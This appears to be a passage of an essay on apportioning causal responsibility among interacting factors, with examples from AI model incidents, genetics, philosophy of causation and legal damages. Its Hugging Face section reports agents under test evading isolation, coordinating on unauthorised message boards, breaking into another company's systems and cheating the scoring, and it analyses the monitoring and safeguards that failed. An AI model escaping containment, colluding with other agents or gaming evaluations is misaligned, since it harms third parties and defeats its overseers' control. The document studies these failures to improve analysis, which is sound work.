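| Order | Infrastructure | Agent's policy | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the messages, then replace the agent | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Replace the agent, then repair the messages | 0% | 85% | 15% |

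Most of the loss occurs only when messages are unreliable and the agent can't handle them, so attributing 75% of it to the infrastructure is no more accurate than attributing 85% to the agent. Fixing either problem would remove most of the loss, so the company would do better to compare the costs of the two repairs.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Infrastructure faults can also be hard to find when each affects different users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three separate bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September. One bug, introduced on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The other two, introduced in late August, affected how models chose their next token, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers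 to English prompts.

Anthropic says the overlap between the bugs made them particularly difficult to diagnose. They had different symptoms and affected different models and hardware platforms at different rates, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. The company's usual evaluations also failed to detect them. Fixing one bug would not have ended the complaints, so engineers could have wrongly concluded that the bug hadn't caused any of them. Comparing results separately for each model and platform would have made each bug easier to see.

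The causes also interacted. The routing bug initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Without the bug, none of those requests would have been misrouted, and without the routine change, the rate would presumably have stayed near 0.8%. The attributable fractions for that hour are therefore 100% for the bug and about 95% for the routine change, which would have been harmless without the bug.

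An earlier workaround had hidden another bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 after rewriting the code they thought had made it necessary, and this exposed a deeper fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The incident required both the fault and the removal. An investigator who looked only at recent changes would have found the removal but could have missed the fault.

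### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they found ways to message each other and reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

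Two accounts appeared on August 26, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

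OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Elsewhere in its report, it names flaws in an internal service that the agents shared, training that had rewarded cheating, the absence of safeguards it uses in its products, and early signals that could have led to a faster response.

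Wijk and colleagues agree about the impossible tasks, the shared service, the messages and the unusually persistent model, and they also name a mistaken belief. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they thought the scoring program would check how they got the answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. If OpenAI is right, making the solutions unavailable might have removed the motive. If Wijk and colleagues are right, accurately describing the scoring to the agents might have removed it, but agents that knew about the missing check would probably have cheated on the test instead.

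Agreement between the accounts does not confirm everything in OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 records that OpenAI gave them, but they did not see its report before publication or check its claims. Their investigation did not cover the earlier events in training or OpenAI's handling of the incident.

OpenAI presents several kinds of evidence about what might have prevented the incident.

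| Condition | OpenAI's evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22% that no model had solved | Whether agents with solvable tasks would have started a board themselves |
| Long reasoning | Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the board | Whether a lower limit would have prevented the attack or delayed it |
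| Training | Cheating and probing of the environment increased during training | Whether rewards or growing ability caused the increase |
| Missing product harness and system prompt | In a new test, adding both cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by up to 100 times or more | How much each contributed |
| Missing automatic reviewer | A reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in the recorded runs OpenAI tested | What the agents would have done after a block |

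Only the test of the harness and system prompt changes a condition and then measures how agents behave. OpenAI describes the result as preliminary. Running the test once with only the harness changed and once with only the prompt changed would separate their effects.

The new test measures individual agents, but the incident involved many. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. In a made-up example with 20,000 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of starting an attack, at least one would almost certainly do so. If a safeguard cut each agent's chance to 0.01%, the probability of at least one attack would still be 86%. An attack by two or three agents might achieve much less than one by 700, but a large reduction in each agent's tendency to misbehave could still leave the risk of an incident high.

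With so many agents, removing one might also have changed little. The rule of choosing the earliest decisive error would assign the incident to an early participant, such as the agent that started the main message board. But another agent had started a less popular board about five hours earlier, so the others would probably have found a way to communicate without the main board's creator.

The technical flaws were also partly redundant. OpenAI discovered on July 5 that agents had compromised the shared service, and it blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the end of July 9 agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. Fixing the earlier flaws did not prevent the attack. But if we count all the flaws in the service as one factor, removing it might well have prevented the attack, because the agents relied on the service both to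 communicate and to reach the internet.

OpenAI could have intervened earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but they advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

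This history weakens one of OpenAI's claims about prevention. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if that is right, the alert would have prevented the attack only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI has since changed its response procedure too, and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The benefit may depend on both the monitoring and the new procedure.

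The missed warnings may also have contributed to the incident through training. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new message board in July came from a model it had trained while an earlier board and unintended internet access were available. Stopping that activity in May might therefore have changed what the model learned and also closed the flaws sooner. An analyst who counts the late response and the training as separate causes would have to decide which of them to attribute this indirect effect to.

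The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the internal model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain why one model played a larger part, but the models may have differed in many other ways. OpenAI found individual cases in which training had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and this behaviour became more common as training continued. A more capable model might also find more ways around restrictions without that reward.

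The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused the misbehaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI could take a version of the model from before the cheating increased and continue training it twice, once with the original rewards and once without rewards for cheating. Testing both models in a secure copy of the July environment, with and without the impossible tasks, would show whether the training alone was enough to produce the behaviour or whether the impossible tasks were also needed.

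## When order-dependence defeats a causal claim

An experiment like this could show that the incident required both the training and the impossible tasks, but not what share of it each caused. Some scientists and philosophers argue that such shares often don't exist. The best-known version of the argument comes from genetics.

### Lewontin's argument

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticized the use of heritability, the share of a trait's variance associated with genetic differences, as a guide to whether anyone could change the trait. A trait can have a heritability of 1.0 in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism.

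In Lewontin's example, two men build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Researchers who can't divide a trait between genes and environment often divide its variance instead, but he argues that this answers a different question. Someone who wants to change the trait needs the "norm of reaction", which is the trait that each genotype produces in each environment.

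The same problem arises with AI models. Suppose model A completes 80% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, while model B completes 60% of both. A company splits its work evenly between the two models and gives each the same mix of tasks.

| Short tasks | Success of A | Success of B | Variance due to model | Due to task length | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 60% | 47% | 26% | 26% |
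| 50% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% | 60% | 47% | 26% | 26% |

Each model's performance on each type of task is the same in every row, yet the choice of model accounts for anywhere from none to almost half of the variance. The top and bottom rows have identical shares, although A is better in one and B in the other. In the middle row, the choice of model accounts for none of the variance, but using only model A would double the variance, because A is more sensitive to task length. Lewontin also warned that removing a source of variation can increase the total.

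He also argued that a small interaction in one population doesn't show that the factors act separately, because a narrow range of conditions can hide their interaction. In data on fruit-fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome, the curves relating survival to temperature often crossed. He concluded that researchers should "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

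### Correlated factors whose effects add up

Lewontin made one exception, for cases where the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. An analysis of variance can then reveal how genes and environment affect the trait, but the exception does not extend to their shares of the variance. In Cain and Watts's schools example, a unit of school quality always had the same effect, while its share of the variance ranged from zero to one half. For correlated factors whose effects add up, the argument therefore defeats causal claims based on a factor's share of the variance but not claims about its effect, provided that the analyst can estimate the effect without confounding.

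Correlation can also hide how a factor acts. Lewontin describes a chain in which genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and discrimination lowers income. An analysis of variance would show economic success as heritable, although ending the discrimination would break the chain. Similarly, if cheaper chips lead developers to use more compute, an analysis that counts release date first attributes the resulting gains to date. That may be the correct total effect of date, but it doesn't predict what would happen if developers stopped increasing compute.

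Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from measurable factors. After researchers see that plant varieties perform differently in different places, they still have to find out which genes and growing conditions are responsible. Similarly, a full table of models and harnesses shows which combinations work best, but not which part of a model's training made it better.

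### Sober and Northcott on causal strength

In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay first published in 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) asks when we can say how much each cause contributed to an effect. If gravity and electricity both accelerate a particle, we can tell which matters more, because one law gives the gravitational force and another gives the electrical force. A corn plant's height has no such components, since neither genes nor environment would produce any height alone. Sober concludes that "there is no such thing as *the* way science apportions causal responsibility".

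This comparison helps distinguish correlation from interaction. If heavier particles usually carried more charge, it might be hard to separate the two forces with a regression across many particles, but we could still use the laws to calculate each force on each particle. The same may be true of compute and algorithms to the extent that their effects are additive on some scale, and experiments could then supply the missing law. But when a leak requires both an agent's training and its network access, the two have no separate contributions that a better experiment could find.

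Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, rejects Sober's conclusion and proposes one definition for physics and biology:

strength of a cause = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

E is the amount of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the level we compare it with, and W is the background, which is held as constant as possible. Sober had described a case in which Holmes shoots Moriarty, but Watson would have done so if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot has a strength of 1 compared with nobody shooting, and 0 compared with Watson shooting. Northcott thinks our conflicting intuitions about the shot come from these two comparisons.

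Even when factors neither correlate nor interact, their ranking can depend on the comparison. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, imagines a farm that uses three fertilizers and three breeds of plant in equal proportions. An analysis of variance gives fertilizer a score of 5,400 and breed a score of 150. But the farmer has to choose among particular changes:

| Change | Gain in average height |
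|---|---|
| Raise expensive fertilizer from a third of plants to 40% | 3 |
| Raise expensive fertilizer from a third of plants to half | 7.5 |
| Raise the genetically modified breed from a third of plants to two thirds | 2.5 |
| Use only the genetically modified breed | 5 |

If the same budget pays for either the larger fertilizer change or the smaller breed change, the farmer should buy fertilizer. If it pays for either the smaller fertilizer change or a complete change of breed, the farmer should change the breed. Cain and Watts advise comparing effects per dollar for the same purpose.

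Northcott's definition makes claims about effects precise, but it doesn't divide an effect into shares. When factors interact, a cause's strength depends on the background conditions, and the strengths needn't add up to the whole effect. If both inputs are essential, each gets full credit, which is why *Comparing apples with oranges* suggests calling such comparisons trivial rather than meaningless. When factors are correlated, the definition specifies the comparison an analyst needs, but the data may not contain it. Northcott accepts that researchers may then have to look for better-controlled data.

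### Shares as a convention

Philosophers still disagree about whether one cause of a single event can be more of a cause than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, argue that it can't. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire, but a careless smoker might have started one anyway. Oxygen was more necessary for the fire, while lightning came closer to being sufficient. Baron and colleagues think people should directly report necessity, sufficiency or whatever else matters to them, since calling one of these "the degree of causation" adds nothing.

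Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) reply in *Degrees of Token Causality* that degrees of causation can be useful without a unique measure. Scientists often have too many causes to consider and need some way to decide which to act on. One map of the causes of obesity, for example, has 108 factors and roughly 300 links. The paper also cites experiments in which people were fully confident that something was a weak cause, so a low rating doesn't always mean that people are unsure.

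This reply supports using rough rankings to set priorities. It doesn't support a single percentage when reasonable measures disagree.

A more modest defence of the Shapley value is that people who have to divide a cost can accept its conditions as fair without believing that the resulting shares describe nature. This defence works fairly well for interacting factors with known effects. The rule splits a joint effect of two factors equally, which is sensible if there is no reason to assign more of it to either one. The defence works less well for shares of explained variance among correlated factors, because the rule can credit a factor that has no effect, and few people would accept that as fair. In the earlier example, date predicted scores only through its correlation with compute but still received almost a third of the explained variance.

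### Which claims survive

These arguments affect different claims in different ways.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A factor had some effect, or removing it would have prevented a failure | A comparison with and without the factor, in a stated background |
| One factor mattered more than another | A larger contribution in every defensible order |
| A factor accounts for a certain percentage | A stated rule, scale, baseline and list of factors |

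An order is defensible unless causal knowledge or the decision at hand rules it out. For example, a developer who has already committed to a new model has no reason to consider what a new harness would have added to the old one.

With two factors, the claim that A mattered more than B holds in both orders only if A alone produces more than half of the gain they produce together and B alone produces less than half. Suppose A alone produces a gain of a, B alone produces b, and together they produce T. If A comes first, it receives a and B receives T − a, so A receives more if a is greater than half of T. If B comes first, it receives b and A receives T − b, so A receives more if b is less than half of T.

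In the running example, compute alone explains 0.64 of the variance, date alone explains 0.49, and the two together explain 0.65. Each alone explains more than half of the joint total, so whichever is entered first gets the larger share, and neither gets it in both orders. In the harness example, where the score rises from 20% to 70%, the new model alone adds 20 of the 50 points and the new harness alone adds 10. Each alone adds less than half of the gain, so whichever is added second gets the larger share. Order changes the result in the first example because compute and date overlap, and in the second because the model and harness interact.

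Other causal claims hold in either order. Tice and colleagues spread documents about aligned AI throughout pretraining. Before post-training, the documents alone lowered misalignment by 35.5 points, filtering alone lowered it by 13.8, and the two together lowered it by 40.5. The documents account for more of the reduction even if filtering is counted first, with 26.7 points to filtering's 13.8.

This test is stricter than complete dominance. Compute completely dominates date, but date still receives more credit when it comes first. With three or more factors, an analyst has to check every defensible order.

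If a regression leaves out a common cause, such as investment, one predictor can rank above another whatever order they are added in, even when neither affects the outcome. The analyst therefore needs evidence that the predictors have effects before comparing them.

### Rerunning an analysis under every reasonable choice

Order is only one of the choices that can change a result. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the reasonable options for each choice, run the analysis for every combination, and report all the results. This makes it harder to select a favourable analysis and shows which choices affect the result.

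For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, while GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% with max effort and 99.9% with high effort in the Provider Adapter harness. The new model's share of this gain depends on whether we change the model or the harness first, the scale we use to measure the gain, Astra's effort setting, and which earlier estimate we use for Sol's missing Provider Adapter score (about 22% or about 33%).

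| Scale and effort | Model first | Model second, Sol at 22% | Model second, Sol at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, max | 60% | 84% | 72% |
| Points, high | 51% | 84% | 73% |
| Log-odds, max | 44% | 82% | 74% |
| Log-odds, high | 28% | 87% | 81% |

The new model's share ranges from 28% to 87%, so no single percentage is informative without the choices behind it. In percentage points, the new model accounts for most of the gain whatever the order. This is not true in log-odds when the model comes first, because that scale greatly stretches the difference between scores near 100%. Anyone who claims that the new model accounts for most of the gain should explain why percentage points are the better scale here.

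The model accounts for more than half of the gain in 10 of the 12 results, but this doesn't mean the claim has an 83% chance of being right, because adding another assumption about Sol's missing score would change the fraction without adding evidence. Measuring that score would be more useful, since it would replace the last two columns with one.

The quality of a multiverse analysis depends on which options it includes. Including an analysis that is plainly wrong, such as controlling for a mediator to estimate a total effect, widens the range of results for no good reason. Leaving out an important confounder can make every result wrong in the same way.

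### Dividing damages among wrongdoers

A court that makes two wrongdoers pay for one loss has to divide it between them. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines whether courts could do this by comparing causes, given that "a more important cause" has several meanings.

Suppose a software supplier and its customer both make security mistakes. The supplier's mistake alone would have caused $300,000 of damage and the customer's alone $100,000, but together the two mistakes cause $1 million of damage to other people.

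| Method | Supplier | Customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage each would have caused alone | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Damage each could have prevented | $900,000 | $700,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Shapley value | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

The victims receive $600,000 too little if each party pays only for the damage it would have caused alone, and $600,000 too much if each pays for all the damage it could have prevented. The Shapley value charges each party for the damage it would have caused alone, plus half of the $600,000 in damage that required both mistakes.

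The supplier can reasonably object to paying more than the $900,000 it could have prevented. If the customer pays the rest, the customer can object to the supplier paying less than $300,000, because the customer would then have to pay more than the $700,000 it could have prevented. Any supplier payment between $300,000 and $900,000 is within these limits. The facts about causation don't determine that the supplier should pay $600,000, so a court would need a further reason to choose that amount, such as the principle that neither party should bear more of the joint damage than the other.

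The result also depends on how the court counts the parties. If the customer's mistake required failures by two companies, and the court counts them separately, the supplier's Shapley payment falls from $600,000 to $500,000.

Another objection is that damage may be the wrong basis for liability. Baron and colleagues imagine two directors of a bankrupt company. One was mildly negligent and lost $1 million, while the other was extremely negligent and lost $100,000. These losses add up, so the first director's share is 91% in every order, but a court might reasonably consider the second more liable. Illari and colleagues, who defend degrees of causation, agree that such degrees can't determine moral responsibility. A court could use the Shapley value to divide the joint damage, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give negligence.

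### Acceleration attributable to AI

AI developers face a similar problem when they ask how much their own models speed up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model doesn't cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Research may also speed up when a company buys more chips or hires more people, so faster research alone wouldn't show that a model had crossed the threshold.

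Take a threshold of a sustained doubling in the pace of research due to AI, and some invented figures for a company's pace:

| | Last year's compute and staff | This year's compute and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI assistance | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| With AI assistance | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The company's pace has tripled. If we count AI first among the causes, it multiplies the pace by 1.6, which leaves the company below the threshold. If we count it last, it multiplies the pace by 2.0, and the company reaches the threshold. The geometric mean of the two is about 1.8.

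To find out how much the company depends on AI now, we should add AI last, comparing the company's present pace with the pace it would have without AI but with the same compute and staff. But without AI, the company might have hired more researchers and used the chips that run its AI assistants for experiments. If its pace would then have been 1.7, AI multiplies it by only 1.8. Whether the company has crossed the threshold depends on which of these two backgrounds we choose, and we can't use past data to choose between them, because AI use, compute and staff have probably all grown together.

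Anthropic considers the trend in its models' capabilities, internal measures of research acceleration, and tests on set tasks. A steeper trend would show that progress had sped up, but not why. Tests on set tasks can compare models under fixed conditions, but a model that finishes a task twice as fast won't double the pace of research if researchers have to wait for chips. Assigning AI assistance to some projects at random would measure its effect with present compute and staff. But if the assisted teams used more of the company's shared chips, they might slow the other teams, making the difference between the two groups larger than the benefit to the company.

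Outsiders can't check all of the evidence behind such judgements. METR says the evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, included a nonpublic document with some results of the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

A company doesn't always need an exact share to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. If AI multiplied the pace of research by 1.2 when counted first and 1.3 when counted last, it would be below a threshold of 2 in either order. Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 is "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers suggests that it sees a wide margin on replacing people, which is a different question from the pace of research. The order will matter more as the estimates approach the threshold.

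### A reporting checklist

A report that attributes a gain or failure to several factors should state:

1. The outcome, the population, and whether the analysis divides a variance, a gap, a risk or a single event.
2. The baseline and scale, with the reasons for choosing them.
3. The factors, including any that the analyst has grouped or left out.
4. The outcome for each combination of factors, with estimated values marked as estimates.
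5. The evidence that each factor affects the outcome, including any assumed causal graph.
6. Each factor's smallest and largest contribution across the defensible orders, and the reason for excluding any order.
7. The rule behind any single percentage, and its sampling error.
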